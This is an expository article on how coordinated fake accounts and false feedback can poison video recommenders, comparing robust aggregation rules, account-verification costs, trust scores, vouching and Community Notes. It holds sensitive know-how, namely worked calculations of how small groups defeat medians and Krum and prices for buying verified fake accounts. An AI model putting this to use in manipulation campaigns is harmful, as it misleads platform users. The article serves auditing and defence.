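#### Why the group couldn't suppress a category

The simulated group failed to single out a popular category of videos for suppression, which a real group might well want to do. When De Toni and colleagues had the group reject every video in one such category, the category lost about as much exposure as it did when a group rejected the same number of videos at random. This was true at every group size they tried.

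The calibration counts how many videos each user rejected, regardless of which ones, so a false click on a survivor's video tightens the cut-off for all videos as much as a false click on a cooking video does.

This is reassuring only if the platform doesn't retrain the classifier with the same clicks as labels. If it did, the classifier could learn to score the targeted category as unwanted. The experiment did not include retraining, so it can't measure how strong this effect would be.

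A stricter cut-off can also hurt one category more than another by accident. With no attackers present, De Toni and colleagues found two categories that users rejected equally often but the classifier scored differently. When the system was set to halve unwanted videos, one category lost almost 30 per cent of its exposure, while the other's exposure hardly changed. A group that tightened the cut-off could therefore damage a category that the classifier already scores inaccurately, but it couldn't choose which one.

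#### A separate cut-off for each user

De Toni and colleagues propose calibrating each user's cut-off from their own history, so that false clicks affect only the recommendations of the person who made them. Under the strongest attack, this raised honest users' nDCG by up to 0.3 and their recall by up to 0.4 compared with the shared cut-off, and removed about 99 per cent of the repeats.

Some of that improvement is probably unrelated to the attack. Most people reject very little, so a personal cut-off rarely has to remove much. The system replaced only about 1.5 of each user's 20 videos on average.

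The remedy needs a lot of data about each person. Because of the safety margin in the calibration formula, the system needs at least 666 held-out records to guarantee a rate of 0.15 per cent, even for someone who has never rejected anything. A regular Kuaishou user would reach that number quickly, but a new user wouldn't, and De Toni and colleagues suggest starting new users with a preset tolerance. Personal cut-offs also don't protect a model from false clicks in its training labels.

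### A handful of fake accounts can promote an item

The click experiment is about making recommendations worse. Some of the most relevant evidence on promoting an item comes from shops, games and films. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) added fake accounts to public datasets, retrained three standard recommenders and counted how many real users then had a chosen item among their top 20 recommendations. Their attack had an effect with fake accounts equal to 0.05 per cent of the user base, whereas they say earlier attacks typically needed more than 1 per cent.

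The attack promotes an item indirectly. Its fake accounts interact with both that item and a second one that is easier to recommend to the intended audience. The recommender learns to associate the two and starts recommending the first to people who seem likely to want the second. On a video platform, a hoax could reach the audience of a popular news clip in this way, much as the relabelled Hogg footage may have gained credibility from the original report.

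| Dataset | Fake accounts at 0.05% | Average interactions per item | Users shown the item, no attack | Users shown the item, with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 5 | 8 | 0% | 0.38% |
| Steam games | 7 | 34 | 0% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens films | 1 | 233 | 5.8% | 6.2% |

These figures are for the recommender on which the attack worked best, or nearly best, in the first two datasets. The effects for games were smaller on the other two recommenders, at 0.24 and 0.12 per cent.

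The percentages are small and represent few people. All the results for books are whole multiples of 0.0952 per cent, which suggests the test covered about 1,050 readers. If so, five fake accounts put the book in front of about four real readers (0.38 per cent), and ten put it in front of about twelve (1.14 per cent).

For films, the increase may be noise. Without any attack, 5.8 per cent of users saw the film in one set of runs and 5.4 per cent in another, a difference as large as the one the attack made.

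The number of interactions per item suggests why a few accounts could matter at all. The average book in the dataset has only about eight, so five fake readers are a big addition. The average film has 233, and one fake viewer disappears among them. (A fourth dataset, of art supplies, doesn't fit this pattern so neatly. Its items have only about five interactions on average, yet four fake accounts had a weaker effect there than five had on books.)

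This attack is more realistic than the experiments on images because the attackers didn't know which recommender they were attacking, though they had part of the platform's data and used it to train a stand-in model. Mao and colleagues say that attackers who need only a few fake accounts still face other obstacles, such as the cost of registering them and the platform's bot detection.

### Applying the results to a live platform

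An auditor can't apply the figures in these experiments to YouTube or TikTok. The loss of 0.2 in nDCG comes from one recommender, one month of Kuaishou data and one rule for filling gaps. The damage at 5 per cent false labels comes from tests on small image classifiers whose inner workings the attackers knew in full. Results from attackers with that much knowledge are better treated as evidence of what is possible than as forecasts of what viewers will do.

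The theorem about clicks does apply to any platform that calibrates a shared cut-off in the same way, because an auditor can put the platform's own numbers into it. The result depends on the group's share of the held-out users, so a group needs more accounts to have the same effect on a larger platform. If a platform with two billion users draws 4,000 of them at random, El Mhamdi's 20 accounts will almost certainly not be among them. Even the 575,000 mass-produced accounts that Meta found would contribute only about one. A group would need 20 million accounts to supply 40 of the held-out users.

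Those figures hold only if the sample is random. If the platform calibrates separately for a small country, or samples only people who have used the feedback buttons, a group's share of the sample could be many times higher. The auditor should ask how the platform draws the sample before relying on the sample's size.

For a model that learns from feedback, the auditor should compare the group's size with the number of honest people who have reacted to the particular video so far, because the size of the whole platform is a poor guide to safety.

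The experiments also measure different kinds of harm, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others. For example, overall accuracy can hold up even if one hoax now ranks first for one search. De Toni and colleagues note that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to consider coordinated manipulation when they assess their risks, so an auditor in the EU has a legal reason to examine promotion and suppression separately.

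The auditor should be most careful with the finding that a group can't suppress a chosen category. Before accepting it for a live system, the auditor has to find out whether the same clicks are ever used as training labels and, if so, repeat the test after the model has been trained on them.

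## Choose a rule for combining users' gradients

Averaging made many of those attacks possible. A platform can instead use a different aggregation rule to combine many gradients into one update. Several rules limit what a few dishonest participants can do, but nearly all need an honest majority, and El Mhamdi's 20 accounts might well outnumber the honest people who have reacted to a new video.

### A weighted average is no safer than a plain one

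*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) studies a server that receives gradients from n machines, up to f of which are Byzantine. The Byzantine machines know the server's rule for combining gradients and can see what the honest machines send. If the rule is a mean, one Byzantine machine can set the result to any value, as in the earlier example of an attacker sending −150. The paper proves that the same is true of any rule that multiplies each gradient by a fixed non-zero weight and adds the results.

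Giving a suspect machine a smaller weight doesn't help, because the machine can send a proportionally larger gradient. A weight of zero would stop the attack, but the server would have to know which machine to exclude.

One click can't do this, but an account's total can grow large if the platform adds up everything the account does. Suppose five honest users flag a hoax once each. The slope for a flag is p, which varies slightly because the model makes a different prediction for each viewer. The five slopes are 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Two coordinated accounts then approve the hoax 20 times each at p = 0.5. Each approval has a slope of −0.5, so each account totals −10. The mean of the seven totals is −17.5 / 7 = −2.5, so training raises the hoax's score.

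### What the other rules do with the same seven numbers

**Clipping** limits each account's total to a magnitude of 1 before the platform averages them. The two coordinated accounts' totals go from −10 to −1, and the mean is (2.5 − 2) / 7 = 0.071. The hoax's score falls, but slowly, and a third coordinated account would make it rise.

**Median.** The middle value of the seven is 0.5. For gradients with many coordinates, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each coordinate separately. In this example, the median would stay positive until a fifth coordinated account joined.

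The **trimmed mean** drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values on each coordinate and averages the rest. Dropping two from each end leaves 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.467. The number dropped from each end must be at least the number of attackers and less than half of all participants, according to *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019).

The **geometric median** is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. For single numbers it is the ordinary median, but for gradients with several coordinates it can differ a lot from the coordinate-wise median. If three users each flag a different video, their gradients might be (0.5, 0, 0), (0, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5). The coordinate-wise median is zero everywhere, so the three flags have no effect on the model. The geometric median is 0.167 on every coordinate.

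**Krum.** Blanchard and colleagues' rule picks one of the submitted gradients. It scores each gradient by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then keeps the gradient with the lowest score. With seven gradients (n) and two assumed attackers (f), that means three neighbours. A gradient of 0.5 has two neighbours at distance 0 and one at distance 0.1, so its score is 0.01. The scores for 0.4 and 0.6 are both 0.03, and each −10 scores about 218, so Krum picks 0.5.

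Krum adds up a gradient's squared distances to only its nearest neighbours, because two attackers can defeat a rule that uses the distances to all the other gradients. One attacker sends −100, which pulls the mean of all seven gradients down to −16.25, and the other sends −16.25. The gradient nearest the mean always has the smallest sum of squared distances to the whole group, so a rule that used every distance would choose −16.25. Under Krum, that gradient scores over 800, because its three nearest neighbours are all honest and far away.

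**Bulyan.** *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) introduced this rule, which repeatedly runs another rule, such as Krum, to select n − 2f gradients. Then, on each coordinate, it averages the n − 4f selected values closest to the median. With 11 participants and two attackers, it selects seven gradients and averages three values per coordinate. It needs at least 4f + 3 participants, so it can't handle two attackers among seven.

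| Rule | Result for the seven gradients | Most attackers it tolerates among 1,000 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −2.5 | 0 | A running total |
| Clipped mean, limit 1 | 0.071 | No fixed number, since each attacker's pull has a cap | A running total |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.5 | 499 | Storing every gradient and finding the middle of each coordinate |
| Trimmed mean, two from each end | 0.467 | As many as it drops from each end, up to 499 | Much the same as the median |
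| Geometric median | 0.5 | 499 | Repeated passes over all the gradients |
| Krum, two assumed attackers | 0.5 | 498 | Comparing every pair of gradients |
| Bulyan | Needs 11 participants | 249 | Krum's comparisons, repeated selection and larger batches |

Krum's computing time grows with the square of the number of participants. For 10,000 accounts it has to compare about 50 million pairs of gradients, each possibly millions of numbers long. (A small change to the rule, described in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), lets it tolerate any minority of attackers, but the comparisons remain.)

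### Small disagreements leave room for a large lie

Krum measures the distance between whole gradients. In a large model, honest gradients are far apart because they differ slightly on very many coordinates, so an attacker can change a single coordinate by a large amount and still be no farther from the other gradients than an honest user is.

Suppose the model has 10,000 parameters and two honest gradients typically differ by 0.1 on each. Their squared distance is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. If an attacker sends the average of the honest gradients, its squared distance from each of them is only about 50, because gradients lie closer to their average than to one another. The attacker can therefore change one coordinate of that average by √50, or about 7.1, which adds 50 to the squared distance, and still be about as close to the honest gradients as they are to one another. That change is about 71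 times the typical difference between honest gradients on that coordinate.

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* shows that the leeway for such a lie grows at least with the square root of d, the number of parameters. Training may still converge, but a neural network's loss has many places where training can settle, and the attacker can steer it to a bad one. El Mhamdi and colleagues demonstrated this on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Bulyan's second step, which works one coordinate at a time, cuts the leeway to an amount proportional to 1 / √d. A group that wants to promote one hoax would be content to change a few coordinates.

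Rules that choose one user's whole gradient, such as Krum, can also fail when many users each lie about something different. Suppose each of 100 accounts lies about a different video and reacts honestly to the rest. On any coordinate tied to a single video, 99 of the 100 values are honest, so a coordinate-wise median excludes the lie. Krum has to return one account's gradient, and every gradient contains a lie. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that no rule that returns one of its inputs is safe when different participants can be dishonest on different coordinates.

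#### When the model has too many parameters

*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) found a limit on how well the geometric median and the clipped mean resist poisoning. In a linear or logistic regression trained on H honest examples and P poisoned ones, attackers can make any model they like a resting point for training if the number of parameters is at least 169 × (H / P)². That threshold is about 1.7 million parameters with one poisoned example for every 100 honest ones, and 16,900 with one for every ten.

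Against the geometric median, the attackers pick a target model and supply examples that it already fits perfectly, so their gradients at the target are all zero. The honest gradients pull the model away from the target, but only their directions matter. The model stays at the target as long as the honest gradients, each rescaled to length 1, sum to a vector no longer than P, the number of poisoned examples. In a large model, the honest gradients point in almost unrelated directions and mostly cancel out. Hoang shows that the expected average of the rescaled gradients has a length of at most 12 / √D, where D is the number of parameters. For 1.7 million parameters, that is about 0.009. The rescaled gradients of a thousand honest examples then sum to a length of about nine, so ten poisoned examples can keep the model at the target.

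The theorem assumes at least 6,272 × D × ln D honest examples, where D is the number of parameters. For 1.7 million parameters, that is roughly 150 billion examples. Hoang also gives a version for smaller datasets, but it requires more poison. With a billion honest examples, it needs about 87 million poisoned ones, or nearly 9 per cent of the honest number. Honest examples must also be spread evenly in every direction, which real videos surely aren't. Finally, a resting point is only a place where training would stop if it got there.

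More importantly for flags, the attackers in the theorem choose both the examples and the labels. False flags change only the labels, and Hoang expects such attacks to be √D times less harmful. To limit the harm from poisoning, he suggests training on fewer features. In his experiments on synthetic data and on pictures of digits and clothes, a larger model could express more but was also more vulnerable to attack.

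### How the rules did on recommenders

Most published tests on recommenders use federated ones, in which each user's device keeps that user's history, computes changes to the items' embeddings and uploads those changes. A fake user can therefore upload any change, which a viewer on an ordinary video platform can't do.

Yin, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users*, promoted the least-rated item in each of four datasets. Their attack, PoisonFRS, keeps pulling that item's embedding towards those of items that look popular. On a dataset of 10 million film ratings by about 70,000 people, this is how many genuine users then had the film among their top five recommendations:

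| Rule | About 21 fake users (0.03%) | About 35 fake users (0.05%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99% | 100% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 38% | 99% |
| Trimmed mean | 98% | 99% |
| Krum | 98% | 100% |
| Clipping | 19% | 99% |

Without an attack, the figure was 0. HiCS, a defence designed for federated recommenders, did no better than the median. The trimmed mean barely helped at either size.

Those figures don't necessarily refute robust aggregation. The server combines the changes to each item separately, and very few genuine users can have rated the least-rated film in the dataset. The fake users were therefore probably a majority of those sending changes for that film, even though they were only 35 in 70,000 overall.

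*Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a median protects an item only while honest users outnumber attackers among the people who update that item. In the paper's dataset from the games shop Steam, 97 per cent of games have fewer than 200 interactions. If 5 per cent of users are attackers, there are 197 of them, enough to outnumber the honest players of nearly every game.

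In one set of tests, the attackers knew every honest gradient and sent the opposite for all items. The researchers hid one item from each honest user's history, mixed it with 100 random ones and checked how often the model ranked it in the top five. The table shows how much each rule's hit rate fell from its level without an attack.

| Rule | Films, 61 attackers (1%) | Films, 186 attackers (3%) | Films, 317 attackers (5%) | Games, 37 attackers (1%) |
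|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −63% | −71% | −77% | −88% |
| Coordinate-wise median | −5% | −87% | −85% | −38% |
| Trimmed mean | −17% | −87% | −86% | −65% |
| Krum | 0% | −84% | −80% | −37% |
| Clipping | −2% | −5% | −53% | −87% |

When attackers made up 1 per cent of users, the robust rules clearly helped on films. The average film in this dataset has about 270 interactions, so real users usually outnumber the 61 attackers. The average game has only 22 interactions, so the 37 attackers usually outnumber real users. Once the attackers had a majority on most items, the median did worse than the mean, because a majority determines the whole median but only part of the mean.

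Krum's figure was 0 per cent, but without an attack its hit rate on films was about a quarter lower than the mean's (0.24 against 0.31). A platform that uses Krum would therefore make less accurate recommendations even when nobody is attacking it.

Clipping seems to fail more gradually than the median. In a test on a smaller film dataset, the attackers sent random noise instead of opposite gradients. When their share rose from 5 to 10 per cent, the median's loss rose from 15 to 96 per cent, while clipping went from a small gain to a loss of 36 per cent. But clipping was the worst of the robust rules on games, so it isn't always the best choice.

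Both papers include more reassuring results for a platform whose users can only press buttons. Yin and colleagues tested five older attacks in which fake users interact with chosen items and then train normally. On data from the review site Yelp, with gradients combined by a plain mean and no other defence, none of the five put the promoted item in front of more than 2 per cent of genuine users when fakes made up 0.5 per cent of all users. PoisonFRS reached 77 per cent. The older attacks became dangerous when fakes made up 10 per cent of users, with the best reaching 62 per cent of genuine users. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, when 3 per cent of users swapped their positive and negative labels, the undefended model's hit rate fell by 1 per cent on films and 15 per cent on games.

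A carefully aimed campaign of false flags could still succeed despite both results. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attackers got well-chosen label flips past a median because the resulting gradients were normal in size.

### Fifteen honest flags against 20 approvals

If a video has 1,000 honest flags and 20 coordinated accounts approve it, every rule that counts each account once gives the result the honest majority chose. But at the planning rate of one rejection per thousand viewers, a hoax with 15,000 viewers has only about 15 honest flags. If the 20 coordinated accounts approve it once each, they outnumber the honest users without any of them being unusually active.

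At p = 0.5, there are 15 slopes of +0.5 and 20 of −0.5. The mean is −2.5 / 35 = −0.071, and the median is −0.5. Both raise the hoax, the median seven times as fast as the mean.

The median also moves the score p further than the mean does. Under the mean, p settles at 20 / 35 = 0.571, because the flags' downward pull grows as p rises. Under the median, the middle account is always an approving one, so the slope is p − 1 and the score keeps climbing towards p = 1, even though approving accounts outnumber flagging ones by only five.

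Krum makes the same choice. With 35 accounts, it can be set to assume at most 16 attackers, so it scores each gradient by its distance to its 17 nearest neighbours and picks the lowest score. An approving account's gradient has 19 identical ones and scores 0. An honest account's gradient has only 14, so its other three neighbours are approvals at distance 1 and it scores 3. Trimming ten values from each end leaves ten approvals and five flags, and p settles at 0.667. Clipping at 1 changes nothing. Bulyan's guarantee doesn't apply because it can assume at most eight attackers, and there are 20 here.

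The honest side needs 21 flags to win the median, which at the planning rate means about 21,000 viewers.

Counting silent viewers would stop the 20 accounts, but it would also prevent the model from ever learning from rare feedback. Nearly 15,000 people watched the hoax without flagging or approving it. Their gradients are zero, so including them makes the median exactly 0. The same rule would cancel out 1,000 genuine flags on a video with a million viewers. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues combine gradients only from people who interacted with an item, which makes a local majority easy to obtain.

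### When honest users disagree

The minimum error that Farhadkhani and colleagues derived applies even when honest users are in the majority. A small example shows why.

Suppose 35 accounts react to a video at p = 0.5. Thirty flag it, five approve it, and the platform believes that up to five accounts are attackers. If the five approving accounts are the attackers, the honest users all agree, their average gradient is +0.5, and a robust rule should return exactly that. If instead five of the flags are false and the approvals are sincere, the honest average is (25 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.5) / 30 = 0.333. The rule receives the same 35 numbers in both cases, so it must return the same answer. If that answer is 0.5, it is wrong by 0.167 in the second case.

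Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, express this limit as a single number. It is the squared error in the worst case, divided by the variance of the honest gradients, and for every possible rule it is at least

f / (n − 2f)

In the example, the squared error is 0.0278 and the honest variance is 0.139. Their ratio is 0.2, which equals 5 / (35 − 10). Farhadkhani and colleagues' limit is the same result expressed in different units.

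The same paper gives the first proof that MultiKrum, which averages several of the best-scoring gradients instead of keeping one, is robust. For 20 attackers among 1,020 accounts, no rule can get the ratio below 0.02. MultiKrum's ratio is between 0.08 and 1.49 when it averages the best 1,000 gradients, and Krum's is between 1.04 and 5.95. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) had earlier proved an upper limit of 6.12 for Krum. Krum does badly even against few attackers because it returns a single user's gradient, including whatever is peculiar to that user. That is probably why engineers tend to prefer MultiKrum, and these results give some theoretical support for that preference.

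More users don't remove the limit either. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) considers m machines with n data points each, a fraction α of them Byzantine. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the best achievable error is

α / √n + 1 / √(n × m)

Adding participants shrinks only the second term. The first term shrinks when each participant supplies more data, because honest participants' gradients then become more alike. Most viewers react to a given video at most once, so a platform can do little to shrink the first term except lower the share of bad accounts.

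All the guarantees for Krum in Blanchard and colleagues' paper also assume that honest gradients are independent draws from the same distribution. That is reasonable for machines in a data centre that each process a random sample of the data, but viewers choose what they watch and have different opinions about it. The guarantees also require the true gradient to be large compared with the spread of the honest gradients. With seven participants, two of them attackers, it must be more than about 7.3 times the standard deviation. The five honest slopes in the first example average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.063, so they only just pass. If one of those five people had sincerely approved the video, the slopes would fail by a factor of about ten.

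#### Outliers may be a minority with a point

The most serious objection to robust aggregation is that a rule that discards unusual gradients ignores people with unusual views or knowledge. In the example of the 35 accounts, to resist five possible attackers, the rule had to ignore five people who may have been sincere.

Suppose 100 people react to a video in a language that only 30 of them understand. Those 30 flag it because the speaker calls for violence, and the other 70 like the pictures. With the mean, p settles at 0.7, so the flags still count against the video a little. With the median, p approaches 1, as it would if nobody had flagged the video. Survivors of an attack who recognise a false account of it would be in the same position as those 30.

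The objection is weaker when most of the people reacting can judge the label for themselves, as with a video whose title names the wrong city, but it is strong for hate speech or anything local. Clipping each account's total is a reasonable compromise because it limits each account's influence without discarding any feedback, although this means the attackers' feedback also stays in. A platform that uses a median or Krum should at least record whose gradients the rule ignores and check whether those accounts share a language or region.

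### What a platform has to change

All these rules require one gradient per participant, but recommenders usually train on batches of logged events. Applying a robust rule to events can give a worse result than the plain mean. In the original 1,000-against-20 example, the 20 accounts produced 2,000 of the 3,000 events. A median over events would push the hoax towards p = 1, whereas the plain mean stopped at 0.667.

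So the training pipeline has to keep the account ID with each event, group the events by account, video and query, and reduce each group to one gradient before it applies the rule. Many pipelines may have dropped the account ID by that stage, or may never have needed it.

The platform also has to change how it batches events. Suppose it has ten million active videos and trains on random batches of 10,000 events. A batch then contains one event for every thousand videos, and rarely two about the same video. The median of a single gradient is that gradient, so taking the median can't filter out a malicious one. The platform has to collect feedback on each video for hours or days before combining it, which delays both the attack and the correction.

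Memory is another obstacle. A server averaging the gradients of 10,000 accounts in a model with a million parameters keeps one running total of about 4 megabytes. A coordinate-wise median requires all 10,000 gradients, about 40 gigabytes. Combining feedback on a single video can take less memory. In the linear model described earlier, every account's gradient for that video is its slope, p − y, times the same list of features, so the platform can combine the slopes, one number per account, and multiply by the features once. In a model with user embeddings, the gradients also differ in direction, so this is only an approximation.

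Krum and the trimmed mean also require a setting for the expected number of attackers, and a value that suits a video with 10,000 reactions is too large for one with 35. Zhang and colleagues left both rules out of some of their tests because the number of updates attackers sent varied by item.

A sensible first step is to clip each account's total per video, which requires only a running total and no estimate of how many attackers there are. For labels that most viewers can judge, the platform could add a median once enough separate accounts have reacted. To withstand 20 coordinated accounts, it needs at least 21 honest reactions on the correct side. Until then, it can leave the video's shared score unchanged and send the flags to reviewers, because no rule in the table gets the right answer with 15 honest flags against 20 approvals.

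## Decide whose feedback counts

Counting each account once stops 20 hyperactive accounts from outvoting 1,000 honest flaggers, but it doesn't help if the group spreads the same 2,000 approvals over 2,000 accounts. Approvals again make up 2,000 of the 3,000 reactions, and p settles at 0.667, as it did when every event counted equally. A median or Krum would do worse, because the group is now the majority.

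Equal votes can achieve less as the share of fake accounts grows. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes voting rules that keep the status quo unless a large enough majority wants a change. Suppose a share s of the voters are fake and all of them want the change. For the change to still need half of the genuine voters, the threshold must be s + (1 − s) / 2, or (1 + s) / 2, which is 55 per cent if 10 per cent of voters are fake. Genuine voters can reach that threshold on their own only if 1 − s is greater than (1 + s) / 2, so s must be below one third. In the example, two thirds of the accounts are fake. The platform can then set a threshold high enough to freeze the hoax's score, but any threshold that lets honest users lower the score also lets the group raise it.

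### What 2,000 accounts cost

Most platforms text a code to a phone number before opening an account, but vendors sell ways around this check. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives an average price of $0.11 per verification for TikTok in the year to July 2025. At that price, 2,000 accounts would cost $220. Buying engagement directly may be cheaper, since a 2022 study found that about ten euros bought 200 fake comments.

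Rules on SIM cards raise the price of verifying an account. Across all platforms, a verification averaged $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the US, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo ID rules. At the Japanese price, 2,000 accounts would cost nearly $10,000. But an account registered where verification is cheap can usually join arguments in a country where it is expensive, so a country's rules protect its own users only if the platform considers where each account was registered.

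Platforms can also reject cheap phone numbers. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21 per cent of attempts succeeded with numbers from one big vendor and over 90 per cent with numbers from another. Much of the difference came from the type of SIM. Virtual numbers often carry data that identify them as a business service, and many platforms now block them.

A group that runs many accounts pays much more if each account must keep a phone number than if it only has to show one once. X asks the volunteers who rate its fact-checking notes for a phone number from a trusted carrier. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost at about $3 per account per month, based on cheap prepaid plans, or $6,000 a month for 2,000 accounts. Such rules also shut out some honest people, and they would have done little to stop the Vietnamese mass-reporting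 network, which used many authentic accounts.

There is less evidence on how well platforms remove fake accounts. A platform's published count of removed accounts leaves out the fake ones it missed. The Cambridge purchases are more informative, but they tested only registration, so they don't show how many accounts survive a month of use. Since some fake accounts will get in, the platform also has to decide how much weight to give each account.

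### A record of past accuracy

Facebook began letting users report posts as false in 2015 and passed those reports to outside fact-checkers. Many people reported stories only because they disagreed with them or wanted to hurt a particular publisher. In August 2018, the company confirmed that it was scoring users' trustworthiness from zero to one (Morris, 2018, *Facebook Is Rating How Trustworthy You Are*).

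Tessa Lyons, who ran Facebook's work on misinformation, described how it scored users' trustworthiness in *Facebook is rating the trustworthiness of its users*, a Washington Post story in the Daily Herald. If a fact-checker had confirmed someone's earlier report, Facebook might give that person's next report more weight than one from somebody who flagged articles indiscriminately. A spokesperson said in Gizmodo's *Facebook Pushes Back on Reporting About its User Trust Ranking* that the score covered only people who had flagged false news, and that many trusted flags might just move a post up the fact-checkers' queue.

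Facebook didn't publish a formula, so I use an invented one to illustrate the effect of such a score. Suppose an account's weight is (c + 1) / (n + 20), where n is the number of its past judgements that a fact-checker reviewed and c is the number of those that were correct. A new account has a weight of 0.05, and one that was right eight times out of ten has a weight of 0.3. The platform would have to score approvals as well as flags, since the group here approves the hoax.

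If all 1,000 honest flaggers have the good record and the 2,000 accounts are new, the approvals weigh 100 and the flags 300, and p falls to 0.25. But few people flag anything, so many honest flaggers may lack that record. If only 100 have it and the other 900 are new, the flags weigh 75 and p rises to 0.571.

A group can also build a good record by judging easy cases correctly. If each of its accounts first makes ten correct judgements about obvious spam, 20,000 in total, its weight rises to 11 / 30, or 0.367. Against the honest users with mixed records, p then settles at 0.907, well above the 0.667 it would reach without scoring. Giving credit only for difficult cases, and keeping a separate record for each topic, would make this harder.

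Scoring accuracy still has an advantage over looking for coordination, because it depends on whether reports turn out to be right. In 2018 the activist account Sleeping Giants urged its followers to press technology companies about the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, and Facebook received a flood of hate-speech reports. Some executives wondered whether the flood was a trick, but Facebook banned Jones and his site Infowars. A system that discounted reports because they arrived together would have discounted those too.

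But someone has to check the flags. Meta has since ended third-party fact-checking for US users, so a score like Facebook's would need another source of verdicts there. None of the reports on the 2018 score covers how well it worked, and Lyons declined to name the other signals in case bad actors learned from them.

### Vouching and limited votes

Tournesol, a non-profit platform, asks volunteers to compare pairs of YouTube videos and say which one they would recommend more widely. It limits how much influence an account can have before other people vouch for it. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) gives the algorithms and their settings.

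Tournesol gives a trust score of 1 to people whose email address is at a domain where nobody can easily open many accounts, such as the World Health Organization's who.int. Everyone else starts at 0 and needs others to vouch for them. People who vouch for an account attest that it belongs to a human who uses no other account on the platform, according to *Tournesol* (2021), a paper El Mhamdi co-wrote.

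Someone who vouches for k people passes 0.8 / (5 + k) of their own trust to each, and no account's trust can exceed 1. One fully trusted person who vouches only for a newcomer therefore gives them 0.133, and eight such people would bring the newcomer to the maximum. If that person vouched for a thousand fake accounts instead, they would pass on less than 0.8 in total. The fakes could then vouch for one another, but each round would pass on less than 80% of the trust from the round before, so the total would stay below the sum of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + ..., which is 4. Hoang and colleagues prove that nobody's vouches can add more than four times that person's own trust to the whole system.

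Tournesol then sets voting rights separately for each video. It adds up the trust of the people who rated the video and lets less trusted users share extra voting power equal to 2 plus a tenth of that total. The table applies this rule to the 2,000 accounts, assuming that some of the 1,000 honest flaggers have a trust of 1 and everyone else has 0. It uses the voting rights to weight flags and approvals, which Tournesol doesn't do.

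| Trusted people among the honest flaggers | Voting power of the 2,000 accounts | Voting power of the 1,000 flaggers | Where p settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.452 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 0.154 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 103.7 | 0.074 |

Ten trusted people are enough to defeat 2,000 accounts. Without any trusted people, the ratio of accounts decides the result again. Tournesol has a second safeguard for that case. It pulls every video's score towards zero and lets each unit of voting power move the score by at most 0.1, so two units can raise a video to no more than about 20 on its public scale of −100 to 100.

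One objection to vouching is that it favours insiders. An account has no trust unless a chain of vouches connects it to someone with an approved email address, and a Parkland student is less likely than a civil servant to know such a person. The shared allowance exists because Tournesol's users asked for people without trust to have a say. Insiders can also be careless or dishonest. One trusted person's vouches could add up to 4 units of trust to a group's accounts, which is a lot against ten honest people.

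Tournesol also makes videos easier to suppress than to promote. To favour videos that nearly everyone likes, it uses roughly the 20th percentile of users' scores instead of the median. A group therefore needs about four fifths of the voting power on a hoax to promote it, but only about a fifth of the voting power on an accurate video to suppress it.

In Hoang and colleagues' simulations, a tighter limit on each person's influence gave more protection but was less accurate when most users were honest. The simulations assumed that everyone with an approved address was trustworthy. The live system had over 10,000 active users and 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos, which shows that the method can run, but only at a scale far below YouTube's.

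### Agreement across people who usually disagree

X's Community Notes avoids choosing trusted people. Volunteers write short corrections to posts and rate one another's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Meta and TikTok have adopted similar systems. The algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

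rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall average and iᵤ is how generous the rater is. The two f terms place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the algorithm infers from ratings, and this scale usually resembles political left and right. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's appeal to people of every viewpoint. The algorithm fits all these numbers by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. A note typically needs an iₙ above 0.40.

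For a single note, this is like plotting each rating against the rater's viewpoint and drawing the best-fitting straight line. The slope is fₙ, and the line's height at viewpoint 0 is μ + iₙ. Suppose 30 raters at viewpoint 0.8 find a note helpful and ten at −0.8 don't. Ignoring the penalty and differences in generosity, the line rises from 0 at viewpoint −0.8 to 1 at 0.8, so its height at viewpoint 0 is 0.5. The average μ is about 0.17, so iₙ is 0.33 and the note stays hidden. If 2,000 more accounts at 0.8 rate it helpful, the line doesn't move. If the ten opponents rate it helpful too, iₙ rises to 0.83.

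The 2,000 accounts fail here because the algorithm has placed them all on one side. But *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that the algorithm places a newcomer near the middle, and ratings from the middle affect iₙ most. So the equation still depends on entry rules such as X's phone check.

#### Tests of coordinated rating

The system infers an account's viewpoint from its rating history, so a group can make its members look like opponents. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, used real notes less than two weeks old and simulated accounts to measure how much difference this could make.

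| Notes with a starting iₙ below | Share that fewer than ten added ratings could lift above 0.40 |
|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 1.0% |
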